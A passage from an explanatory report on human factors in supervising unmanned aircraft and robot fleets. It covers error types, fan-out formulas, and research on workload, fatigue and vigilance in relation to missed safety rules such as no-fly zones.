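Finally, the rule may conflict with another. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found such a conflict in Singapore's driving handbooks, where one advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If someone has parked badly on a narrow road with such a line, a self-driving car may be unable to pass without breaking one of the rules. The car can stop and wait without breaking either, but an aircraft with a low battery can't. If its only route home in time includes three steps in the restricted zone, it must break either the zone rule or the battery rule, and the mistake was an earlier order that brought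 it there. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu point out that operators find it hard to anticipate interactions and timings between tasks, especially across several aircraft.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

*Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) divides errors into failures of execution and failures of planning. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, in which the plan was good but the person did not carry it out. In a slip the person does the wrong thing, such as pressing the wrong button, and in a lapse attention or memory fails. Mistakes are failures of planning or problem solving, in which the person does what they meant to do but the plan itself was wrong.

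Forgetting the zone is a lapse. Leaving the zone to a planner that has no record of it is a mistake, and so is failing to foresee a conflict between rules. If nobody told the operator about the rule, the operator has made no error in Reason's sense, though whoever prepared the mission may have. The difference between a lapse and a mistake affects the chance of recovery. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, writes that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and lapses and can go unnoticed for long periods. An operator who forgot the zone may remember it on rereading the command, but one who believes that the planner handles it can reread the command many times without noticing the error.

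Slips do not fit any of the four possibilities. An operator who means to click on location 10, which is outside the zone, may click on 11 instead and send the aircraft into the zone despite remembering the rule. The error is in the command, and the operator misses the rule only if they then fail to notice where the aircraft is going.

Safety specialists also distinguish errors of omission, in which someone leaves out a necessary action, from errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong one. The Western Australian Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Managing human reliability* classes pressing the wrong button as an error of commission. The distinction is less useful when a planner stands between the operator and the aircraft. In the loiter example, the operator omitted an instruction to leave the zone, and the planner then issued an order it should not have. Whether the event counts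 as omission or commission depends on whether an investigator looks at the operator or the planner.

A flight log cannot show what the operator was thinking. It contains the same command and the same waypoints (11, 12, loiter) whether the operator forgot the zone, never heard of it or trusted the planner to handle it. An experimenter therefore cannot learn why people miss rules just by counting violations, and has to ask them or control what they know beforehand.

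### Deliberate violations and unwritten rules

An operator who sees an injured person at location 12 might keep the aircraft there for a third step, knowing that the rule forbids it. The aircraft would then violate a safety property that the operator had not missed. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, would call the operator's decision a violation, meaning a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and would class it separately from errors.

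In his chapter on violations, Reason suggests that many such cases result from conflicts between the rules and the job. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. But sometimes the coupling was too short to connect except at the moment when the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so the shunter had to break the rule or leave the wagons uncoupled. Reason adds that people who break a rule out of necessity often find it easier to work that way and continue out of habit. An operator who knowingly and regularly allows a third step in the zone may eventually stop noticing that it breaks the rule.

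Deliberate violations can also contain mistakes. Reason calls it a "misvention", or mistaken circumvention, when someone breaks a rule on purpose because they misjudge the danger. An operator who stays in the restricted zone believing it is no longer active makes a different error. They think there is no rule to break, so the zone is a missed property even though they chose to stay.

Violations of unwritten rules are harder to classify. For example, the planner might route an aircraft low over an outdoor funeral when nobody has marked the cemetery and no regulation mentions funerals. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define correctness relative to the stated requirements, so the route is correct by their formal definition, though most people would say something went wrong.

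If a local regulation already protected the cemetery before the flight, but nobody had entered it in the planner or told the operator, the operator missed an existing rule through no fault of their own. If people thought of the rule only after the complaints came in, there was no rule for the operator or the planner to miss. Reason observes that organisations keep amending their procedures after the event, usually by forbidding an action that contributed to the last accident.

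He also reports that nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry came from bad procedures. That figure combines unwritten procedures with ones that were wrong, out of date, unworkable or impossible to find, so it can't be used to estimate how common unwritten rules are. In the funeral case, a more attentive operator might have done better than any software that checks plans against a list of rules, because the operator could have looked at the camera picture and turned the aircraft away.

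## How many aircraft one person can supervise

An operator can follow one aircraft from take-off to landing, but an operator with ten can check each only occasionally, so an aircraft may fly an unsafe route for some time before anyone looks at it. Researchers have tried since the early 2000s to work out how many aircraft one person can supervise. Their answers range from three to about a hundred, mainly because they mean different things by "supervise".

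### Fan-out

The usual estimate of how many aircraft one person can supervise depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long an aircraft can go without attention, on average, before its performance drops below a threshold set by the researcher. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore performance, including time to understand the problem, decide what to do and give the command. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, credit Olsen and Goodrich with combining these times to estimate fan-out, the number of identical robots that one person can control effectively.

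Once the operator has dealt with an aircraft, it flies unattended for NT seconds. During that time the operator can deal with NT / IT others, one after another, and return just as the first needs attention again. Counting the first aircraft as well gives:

FO = NT / IT + 1

If an aircraft can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with six others in the meantime, so fan-out is 7. Fan-out rises to 13 if a better planner doubles the neglect time to 120 seconds, or if a better display halves the interaction time to 5 seconds.

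Seven aircraft keep the operator in this example busy all the time, because they need 70 seconds of attention in every 70. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five aircraft would keep this operator busy for 50 seconds in every 70, or 71% of the time, so a cautious limit would be four.

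### Adding the time that aircraft wait

The basic formula also assumes an aircraft gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell describe three reasons it may have to wait. The operator may still be working out how to help it, may be busy with another aircraft, or may not have noticed the problem. They call this last delay waiting due to a loss of situation awareness.

They include the operator's thinking time in IT, and add up the other two delays, queues (WTQ) and lost situation awareness (WTSA), as waiting time:

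WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example, 10 seconds of waiting reduces fan-out from 7 to 60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft took off with their targets and routes already planned, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. There were 7 such events in one half-hour session and 13 in the other.

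Three participants used each of four versions of the display. One showed the schedule as a table of text, and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version used management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators still had to change routes themselves.

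Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. The second case is very close to a missed safety property, but Cummings and Mitchell do not report how many of the delays it caused. They counted a delay as lost awareness only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so the figures exclude cases where an operator was busy with one aircraft and unaware of trouble with another.

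For the busier session, including the waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Users of the display with warnings and suggestions had the most trouble. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft, and by the revised estimate they could not effectively control the four they had.

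These percentages are calculated from the measured delays. Every participant supervised four aircraft, so the experiment did not test performance with two or eight. Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small sample limits how far the results generalize, and they intend the revised formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which probably gave operators less time to notice problems than they would have on a real mission.

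### Experiments that varied the number of vehicles

Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier experiments by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, by Dixon, Wickens and Chang, and by Cummings and Guerlain as showing that one operator can control from 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft, depending on the automation. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, attribute the figure of 12 to Cummings and Guerlain, whose operators redirected missiles to new targets in flight, a narrower job than running a surveillance mission.

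More automation did not always help. Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a target search with different numbers of aircraft. According to Porat and colleagues, management by consent had clear advantages over the other two. A planner that acts without approval saves the operator time, but doesn't necessarily let them supervise more aircraft well.

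Crandall and Cummings tested team size more directly. Twelve people directed 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. The operator gave a robot a destination, and the robot chose a path, which the operator could change. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining sensor images. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying every robot still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

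The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best team size was four to six robots, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

Leaving the maze before the eight-minute deadline is a safety property. Operators missed the deadline because they misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long the map task would take, or because they kept too many robots working near the end. The display warned them in the last minute about any robot that had no order to leave. These results are evidence that operators can get more work done with a larger team while breaking a safety rule more often. They do not show that each robot was at greater risk,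 since a team of eight has twice as many robots to lose as a team of four.

Neither fan-out formula predicted the best team size reliably. The basic formula gave higher estimates when Crandall and Cummings took their measurements from larger teams, because neglect time rose steeply with team size. People with two robots had time to interfere whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight mostly left each robot alone until it arrived. The pilots in *FleetScape* also intervened less with larger fleets. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's habits as well as the planner's quality, and a company that measures it with two aircraft can't assume the same value for eight.

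The formula with waiting times gave fairly consistent estimates across team sizes, but they were too low. One reason may be that it treats the time a robot waits in a queue as lost to the operator, who is helping another robot during that time.

### Fifteen aircraft or three

Porat and colleagues ran a series of laboratory studies with experienced military operators and found that one operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft but control only three. The numbers differ mostly because supervising and controlling are different jobs.

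The figure of 15 aircraft comes from a study in which five operators only monitored the aircraft's health and status, with no cameras to point or mission to run. At first they compared each aircraft's readings with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Each check took five minutes, and the operators, who had five aircraft to look after, could not imagine managing a sixth. They also took an average of three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its planned route.

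The researchers then improved the display. When it showed all the aircraft together and marked each reading as normal, warning or fault, operators detected most faults within about five seconds. A later version showed one status icon per aircraft on the map and alerted operators when an aircraft left its route. With this version, operators noticed route deviations in five seconds and managed 15 to 17 aircraft, but by then the software was doing most of the detection. When the researchers added graphs for tracing a fault to its source, the number of aircraft fell to ten because operators spent more time on each fault.

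The route alert compared the aircraft's position with the planned route, so it would not have caught an unsafe plan. An aircraft that followed its plan exactly through a restricted zone would not have set it off.

Operators doing the job that Porat and colleagues call control also managed the mission and the cameras. Ten operators tried to use three aircraft to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

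In a later study, each operator managed three aircraft watching the same building, using extra tools that could move a camera along a sketched line or make one aircraft follow another. The operators missed 3% of the vehicles entering the building and 3% of those leaving it, while teams of three without the tools missed 1% of each. Having all three aircraft watch one building also made the task simpler, so the tools may not be the only reason one person could manage three aircraft. With four aircraft, lone operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

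### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest numbers of vehicles per supervisor come from OFFSET, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA for using swarms of ground and air robots in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, one commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles plus 30 to 125 simulated ones, all of which took the same commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes RISE, another system tested at the exercise, where the aim was to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

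Adams's commander worked in a virtual-reality headset and had no direct view of the robots. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the commander started its stages one by one. The commander could also order other tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and either name the vehicles or let software choose them. The robots worked out their own routes, and the flying ones returned by themselves when their batteries ran low. In a release from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments. Playbook uses much the same idea on a smaller scale.

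The commander also had help from safety spotters in the field, other team members who swapped batteries and looked after the vehicles, and an experimenter who passed on radio messages. The study therefore shows that one person can command such a swarm, but not that one person can run it without help.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and surrounding noise, using an algorithm. It made 12,181 estimates, one every five seconds, and classed 3.2% of them as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the study in Mobility Engineering Technology, reports that the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This is a long time for small drones whose batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes.

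The 3.2% figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker to the headset, so they took the visual workload values from a model of a different task, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. This is a serious gap because watching is a large part of supervising a swarm. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers filled in the missing readings with plausible values.

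Only two people served as commander, and both had been helping to develop the system since 2017. They knew its faults and its planner far better than an ordinary operator would after a training course. Their results are good evidence of what expert users can do with careful preparation, but give little idea of how many robots an average operator could manage.

### Delivery drones and wildfires

Delivery companies would also like one person to supervise many drones, but when ASSURE, an alliance of universities, studied the idea, American rules barred one person from operating several small drones at once. The Federal Aviation Administration funded the project, known as A26, to find out what such a supervisor would need. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) gives the results.

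ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers, very few of which measured safety, for example by counting collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. Many relied on participants' own ratings of workload, trust or situation awareness. The review also found no field studies of missions like those that companies and emergency services had in mind. The OFFSET study has since reported results from real vehicles, but in a military exercise where printed tags represented people, bombs and buildings of interest.

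The project then built computer models of two jobs. In the first, one person watched up to 100 delivery drones, each flying independently. The modelling software normally added the same workload for every extra drone. ASSURE considered this unrealistic and used a logarithmic function instead, so that each extra drone added less work than the one before. The team based this on research on visual search, because it found no suitable data on people supervising more than about 10 to 15 aircraft. The results for large fleets therefore depend heavily on an assumption that nobody had tested with such fleets.

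In 8,875 simulated runs, workload depended most on the number of drones and on how many took off at once. The lengths of shifts and breaks made little difference. Workload also depended on who dealt with unexpected events, and it rose only slightly when the supervisor could hand them to a specialist colleague.

Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, and thought the drone would resolve most of them itself. At that rate, a company with 7,000 drones would have about 1,000 events a day. One person may be able to watch 100 drones only if somebody else takes over the difficult cases, and a fair count of staff per drone should include that second person.

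The second job was to help fight a wildfire. Some drones dropped small incendiary spheres along a ridge while others kept watch, and the supervisor coordinated them with people on the ground. In this model the supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones. ASSURE suspected that the model exaggerated the workload, because it didn't match its researchers' experience in the field. Still, coordinating a few aircraft could plausibly be harder than watching many independent ones.

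No one supervised drones in the project. ASSURE had planned experiments with people but dropped them in September 2021 in favour of more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. The main report does not recommend a maximum number of aircraft and calls for realistic tests with trained supervisors.

### Why a high fan-out does not make a fleet safe

The experiments with people differed in who chose the routes and in what the researchers counted as poor performance.

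| Study | Vehicles per person | Who or what chose the routes | What counted as poor performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 4 | The mission plan, then the operator when it had to change | Aircraft left waiting for attention |
| Crandall and Cummings | 2 to 8 | Each robot, unless the operator changed its path | Few objects collected, robots lost at the deadline |
| Porat and colleagues, health monitoring | 5 to 20 | A plan made in advance | Slow detection of faults and route deviations |
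| Porat and colleagues, watching a building | 2 to 4 | The operator and software, often by following the camera | Missed vehicles and repeated reports |
| Adams and colleagues | 81 to 93 real, plus simulated ones | The robots, within the commander's orders | High workload, failed missions |

None of these studies gave operators a list of safety rules and counted the plans that broke them. The closest measure is the number of robots lost in the maze. Fan-out measures how many vehicles one person can keep performing adequately, and an aircraft can do its job well while breaking a safety rule. For example, a drone that takes good pictures from inside a hospital's no-fly zone still counts as productive.

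In the earlier example, the operator with seven aircraft comes back to each one after 60 seconds. If an aircraft enters a restricted zone 5 seconds after the operator turns to the next one, and the rule allows it at most 40 seconds inside, it will break the rule 15 seconds before the operator looks at it again. Under the formula, this does not count as a failure, because the aircraft carried on with its mission for the whole 60 seconds.

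Researchers calculating fan-out can base the threshold on safety instead of mission performance, so that neglect time ends at the last moment when the operator could still prevent a violation. For an aircraft with a low battery, that may be several minutes before the violation occurs. This is an improvement, but the formula would still use average neglect time. An aircraft that can usually fly alone for a minute may occasionally need help after 10 seconds, and if it then breaks a safety property, spare time on other flights cannot undo the violation. A safe limit would also have to allow for the shortest neglect times.

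The operator must also notice the problem when looking at the aircraft. Crandall and Cummings's robots displayed a warning when they needed a new order. A planner with no record of a no-fly zone can't warn anyone about it, so the wait due to lost situation awareness may last until the aircraft has left the zone. A very long wait lowers the formula's fan-out towards 1 but never below it, so the formula always allows one aircraft per operator, even if the operator would miss the same unsafe route with only one aircraft to watch.

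Low workload is not proof of safety either. In ASSURE's model, a supervisor whose mind wandered had a lower workload than one who was paying attention, because the model subtracted 10% for the distraction. Adams and colleagues' 3.2% can therefore show that the commander was seldom overloaded, but it cannot show that the commander noticed everything that mattered. (The next section deals with how overload and boredom each lead to errors.)

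Both formulas also assume that the vehicles are independent, but real aircraft share airspace, radio links and landing sites. If one aircraft is late leaving a landing site, the operator may have to delay another, so a single problem requires two interactions. In the earlier example, a second 10-second interaction for every problem would reduce fan-out from 7 to 4, even if no aircraft had to wait for the operator.

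*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) used simulations to study how to get a large fleet out of a cramped launch area. For the exercises, the OFFSET team usually divided the first surveillance tasks by region to reduce the risk of collisions on the way out and back. The vehicles were easier to command as separate groups partly because people had separated them before the mission started.

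Linking aircraft together can also make them easier to supervise. Porat and colleagues let operators fly two aircraft as a pair, with one automatically positioning itself relative to the other. The operators had to control only one camera at a time, and they kept a moving target locked in view 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they flew a single aircraft. The number of separate things an operator has to think about may therefore matter more than the number of aircraft.

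To improve the estimates, Crandall and Cummings built a simulation that used the full spread of measured times instead of averages and modeled how operators chose which robot to help. It estimated objects collected and robots lost separately, so an employer could see how many robots a larger team would lose. The predictions followed the actual trends but were slightly pessimistic, and they were less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured.

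Others doubt that the ratio is the right target. Porat and colleagues describe a debate in which Hancock and colleagues asked whether designers should keep trying to raise it. John Senders replied that one person could usefully handle several machines with suitable displays. He added that the ratio becomes irrelevant if all the operators are treated as a single flexible team.

Porat and colleagues came to favour teams of operators sharing several aircraft. However, teams of three reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for a single operator, because the members did not fully know what the others were doing. In checking routes, the same confusion could leave no-fly zones unchecked because each operator assumes that someone else has checked them.

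## How workload, fatigue and boredom lead to missed checks

An operator can overlook a no-fly zone because five aircraft need attention at once, or because one aircraft has needed none for three hours. In 2016, Humphrey and colleagues named heavy workload and fatigue as causes of such mistakes. Their claim leaves out boredom, which can lead to the same mistake but may need the opposite remedy. Taking two aircraft away from an overloaded operator should help, but doing the same for a bored operator could make them pay even less attention.

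### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's limited attention and time. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from questionnaires, activity logs, side tasks or signals from the body.

The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, along with their own performance, effort and frustration. The score covers the whole session, so two minutes of panic in a quiet hour barely change it. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, add that people can give these ratings only afterwards, so software cannot use them to reduce someone's workload during a mission.

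An activity log can show what share of the time the operator is busy while the mission is running. But it mostly records use of the controls, so an operator who is studying the map to work out whether a route is allowed may count as idle. It also counts a minute of easy work the same as a minute of hard work.

A secondary task is an extra job that people do with whatever attention the main job leaves them, and it adds to their workload. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) describes a NASA simulation in which pilots answered chat messages about the status of their aircraft. The ten pilots with usable response times took an average of 44 seconds to answer with one aircraft, 69 with three and 81 with five. Slower answers suggest that the pilots had less attention to spare, though a pilot who sensibly puts the aircraft first will also answer slowly.

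Heart rate, brain activity and pupil size can track workload continuously without interrupting the operator. But heart rate also rises with anxiety, and pupil size changes with light. None of these measures shows which aircraft the operator has stopped watching.

All four methods estimate how hard someone is working, and none of them shows whether that person compares routes with the rules.

### From overload to a missed rule

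Suppose an operator sends an aircraft through a zone that it must leave within 40 seconds, and plans to turn it out in time. Two other aircraft then raise alerts. The operator deals with one alert while the other waits. Concentrating on that aircraft, the operator skips the next check on the aircraft in the zone and forgets about the zone. By the time the operator returns to the first aircraft and works out where it is, the 40 seconds have passed.

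Experiments have measured parts of this sequence separately, and a simulation by Rorie and colleagues covers several of them. Each pilot controlled one, three and five simulated aircraft in separate 40-minute sessions. The aircraft were modelled on the Reaper, a large military drone. Pilots had to keep them loitering over assigned areas for set times and avoid other traffic. A detect-and-avoid system warned them when another aircraft was going to come too close. Once per session, two such conflicts began at the same time. With three or five aircraft, the display let the pilot focus on only one aircraft at a time.

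| Average result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to one conflict, aircraft in focus | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to one conflict, aircraft out of focus | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft in focus | 14.2 s | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft out of focus | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
| Time spent loitering beyond the assigned period | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
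| Loitering tasks completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Response times run from the alert to the pilot's first new instruction to the aircraft. The number of aircraft made little difference to them, but a second conflict slowed the pilots because one of the two aircraft usually had to wait. Pilots responded to the waiting aircraft in about 30 seconds, which was still soon enough because the double encounters always began with an alert about 55 seconds before the aircraft would get too close. A more urgent type of warning came only 25 seconds before. Pilots answered those warnings faster, in about 11 seconds on average with five aircraft, but a second aircraft in the queue would have had very little time to spare.

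The table also shows a small effect of narrowed attention. With five aircraft, pilots took 3 seconds longer to respond to a single conflict if they were focused on another aircraft. A sound and an on-screen banner alerted them to the conflict, which probably kept the delay short. The effect can be much larger without such prompts. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people who became absorbed in perfecting the schedule lost track of their aircraft.

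Overloaded operators may also skip checks. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, gave 101 students a simulated mission with two surveillance tasks. Higher demands worsened their performance and raised their workload and distress. Wohleber et al. (2019) report that in earlier work with the same type of simulation, overload also led people to leave more surveillance images unopened.

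Lin and colleagues found that participants under heavy demands tended to depend less on the automation, even though it was quite reliable. They had expected these participants to depend on it more to save effort. Conscientious people were especially likely to override it, apparently because they wanted to take charge. An overloaded operator may therefore spend time changing a good plan for one aircraft and fail to check a bad plan for another.

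Pilots in Rorie and colleagues' simulation had to end each loiter at an assigned time, and their display included a stopwatch. With one aircraft, they ended 87% of loiters within 30 seconds of that time. With five, they ended only 25% within 30 seconds, and 45% ran over by at least two minutes. These overruns look like forgotten intentions, but the measurements do not separate pilots who forgot from those who remembered but were busy elsewhere. The overruns only wasted flying time here, but if the loiter had been inside a zone with a time limit, the same delay would have violated a safety property.

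Evidence on recovery after an interruption is less clear. When pilots supervised one aircraft, it averaged 46 seconds off its route after avoiding a single intruder. When they supervised five, the aircraft averaged 66 seconds off route if it was in focus when the conflict began, and 73 if it was not. Some of that is flying time, so the figures only suggest that pilots took longer to resume what they had been doing.

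### Three losses of separation

Rorie and colleagues also counted violations of an actual safety property, the requirement to stay well clear of other aircraft. Roughly, another aircraft must not come within two-thirds of a nautical mile horizontally and 450 feet vertically at the same time, with an extra margin for aircraft closing quickly.

Pilots were responsible for three violations. None happened with one aircraft, one with three and two with five, which is 0%, 1.1% and 2.2% of the conflicts in each condition. In two cases the pilot avoided the other aircraft but returned to course too soon. In the third, with five aircraft, the pilot took too long to respond. All three were mild. (Two further violations came from a fault in the simulated aircraft's performance.)

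The order is what we would expect if workload causes missed safety properties, but three events are far too few to show that it does. A single violation in the one-aircraft condition would have flattened most of the trend. The pilots' workload rose steeply, with summed NASA-TLX ratings of 32 for one aircraft, 66 for three and 76 for five. Violations stayed very rare despite this increase, and Rorie and colleagues describe the detect-and-avoid system as surprisingly adaptable to several aircraft.

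They also removed one pilot from the analysis as an extreme outlier, because the pilot responded slowly and lost separation unusually often. Removing outliers is a common way to keep one person from distorting an average response time. It is harder to justify when measuring rare violations, because an employer with twenty pilots needs to know if one of them repeatedly loses separation.

A route through an unrecorded no-fly zone would also be a harder test, because here the system detected every conflict, displayed it and sounded an alert, so the pilots only had to react. The results show a good deal about how busy pilots respond to a danger that software points out, but very little about whether they would spot one unaided.

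Most other experiments on workload measure slow responses or wrong answers, which matter for safety only under further assumptions. For example, answering a chat message 37 seconds later breaks no rule unless there is a deadline. Even in Rorie and colleagues' simulation, the share of loitering tasks that pilots carried out correctly fell only from 93% with one aircraft to 91% with five, although the overruns became much longer.

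### A simulated operator who slows down when busy

In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) simulated the operator so that designers could compare systems without recruiting new participants for every version. Humphrey and colleagues (2016) cite this work.

Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulates the operator as someone serving a queue. Vehicles, the environment and the operator's own actions generate events that need attention. The operator handles these events in an order set by a strategy, each takes a certain time, and the simulation adds up how long the vehicles wait. A designer can change the mix of vehicles or their autonomy and run the simulation again. Nehme used it to find design changes that would cut average waiting times by 30%, then implemented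 some of the recommendations and confirmed the predicted benefit with further experiments.

In a simple queue, the operator starts the next job as soon as the last one ends. Real operators also take time to notice that a vehicle needs them, and Donmez and colleagues made that delay depend on workload. They measured workload as utilization (UT), the share of time the operator is busy. A vehicle's wait is then:

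wait = time in the queue + attention delay, where the attention delay depends on UT

The attention delay resembles the waits due to lost situation awareness in Cummings and Mitchell's version of fan-out. Donmez and colleagues tested the relation between utilization and attention delay by having 74 people supervise a mixed team of simulated vehicles. Delays were longer when utilization was high. Adding this relation to the simulation made it reproduce the participants' results more accurately and improved its predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

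The relation can matter a great deal when a rule has a deadline. Take an aircraft that has to leave a zone within 40 seconds, again with invented numbers:

| | Operator busy 50% of the time | Operator busy 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the queue | 10 s | 20 s |
| Attention delay | 5 s | 20 s |
| Time to redirect the aircraft | 8 s | 8 s |
| Total | 23 s | 48 s |

The busy operator redirects the aircraft 8 seconds too late. Without the attention delay, the simulation would have given 28 seconds, and the designer would have thought the arrangement safe.

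Being busy and being slow to notice things could also cause each other, since an operator who loses track of a vehicle may have more to repair afterwards. The simulation also adds an aircraft to the queue only when an event needs the operator's attention. A route that nobody has recognised as unsafe generates no such event, so a designer would have to add it by hand, with an estimate of how likely the operator is to notice it.

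### When aircraft join or leave

The number of aircraft an operator supervises can change during a mission as batteries run down or a colleague hands over part of a fleet. Hunt and colleagues tested whether workload depends on how many drones a person was watching a moment earlier. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and at the end participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

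Thirty-four people took part online. In the first study, 16 people watched clips of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched clips of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

Workload ratings seemed to lag behind small changes in the number of drones. When the number had just gone up by two or four, people generally rated a clip as no more demanding, or less so, than when the number had stayed the same. When it had just gone down by two or four, they tended to rate the clip as equally or more demanding. Hunt and colleagues call the first effect easing in and the second workload residue. Both faded when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes had no consistent effect on accuracy, but people did worse after an increase of at least eight drones and better after an equally large decrease.

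Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change produces a mental reset, but they state the hypothesis behind this in two ways. One is that a large enough change overrides the lag, and the other is that larger changes move workload further from its usual level. The ratings fit the first version and contradict the second, because deviations from the usual level shrank as the changes grew.

The lag may also simply reflect a habit of repeating the previous rating. Someone who has just rated the workload of ten drones a 4 may rate twelve drones a 4 as well. This habit would produce the same pattern after small increases and decreases, even if mental effort had adjusted immediately. Accuracy showed no matching effect, which fits this explanation but does not rule out a real carry-over of mental effort.

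For missed checks, the drop in accuracy after large increases is probably the more useful finding. An operator who suddenly takes over eight aircraft may notice less just when there are eight unfamiliar routes to check. However, spotting a vanished drone is very different from checking a route, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring of the first kind. They suggest operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, neither of which the experiment included.

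### Fatigue without a heavy workload

Fatigue is a state of the operator, while workload comes from the job. An operator who slept badly can be tired at the start of an easy shift, and a rested one can be overloaded within a minute. Overload may end when two of the aircraft land, but recovering from fatigue usually takes rest, and the fatigue can last into the next shift.

Long flights make fatigue likely, because crews can hand over to one another and keep an aircraft in the air day and night. Wohleber et al. write that operators of unmanned aircraft commonly report fatigue and difficulty sustaining attention on prolonged missions, citing Tvaryanas and MacPherson's 2009 work on Predator crews doing shift work, among other sources. These reports are good evidence that operators get tired, but they don't measure how often operators miss checks. The Predator crews also had two people for each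 aircraft, so an operator supervising several alone might tire for different reasons.

In Wohleber et al.'s own experiment, participants became fatigued without a heavy workload. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated aircraft, with only about two small tasks a minute. Afterwards they reported much less energy, motivation and alertness, but no more distress. They rated their workload at about 36 out of 100 on average on the NASA-TLX scale. Researchers call this passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do for too long.

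Busy missions can be tiring too. One pilot in Rorie and colleagues' simulation called five aircraft the maximum and suggested two-hour duty periods because the work was exhausting. An employer who looked only at workload would miss passive fatigue, so the small effect of shift length on workload in ASSURE's computer model does not mean that long shifts are safe.

### Vigilance and boredom

Vigilance is sustained attention to signals that are rare or easy to miss. In laboratory tests, most of the decline in vigilance occurs within the first 20 to 30 minutes, close to the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. Wohleber et al. discuss two explanations. The psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues argued that sustaining attention is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. Others think that bored or tired people reduce their effort or disengage. Lightening the task should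 help if the first explanation is right, and making it more engaging should help if the second is.

Wohleber et al. tested these ideas with two surveillance tasks. In the harder one, students had 20 seconds to open a photograph and decide whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in it. The friendly tanks differed only slightly in shape from the enemy ones. In the easier task, students had 30 seconds to open an image and count the green diamonds, again with a suggestion from the software. The software was right about 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

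With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tanks held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when the drop from the starting level had an effect size of about 2 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). With the more reliable software, the decline was shorter and milder. Performance on counting diamonds was unsteady in the first hour but declined much less in the second.

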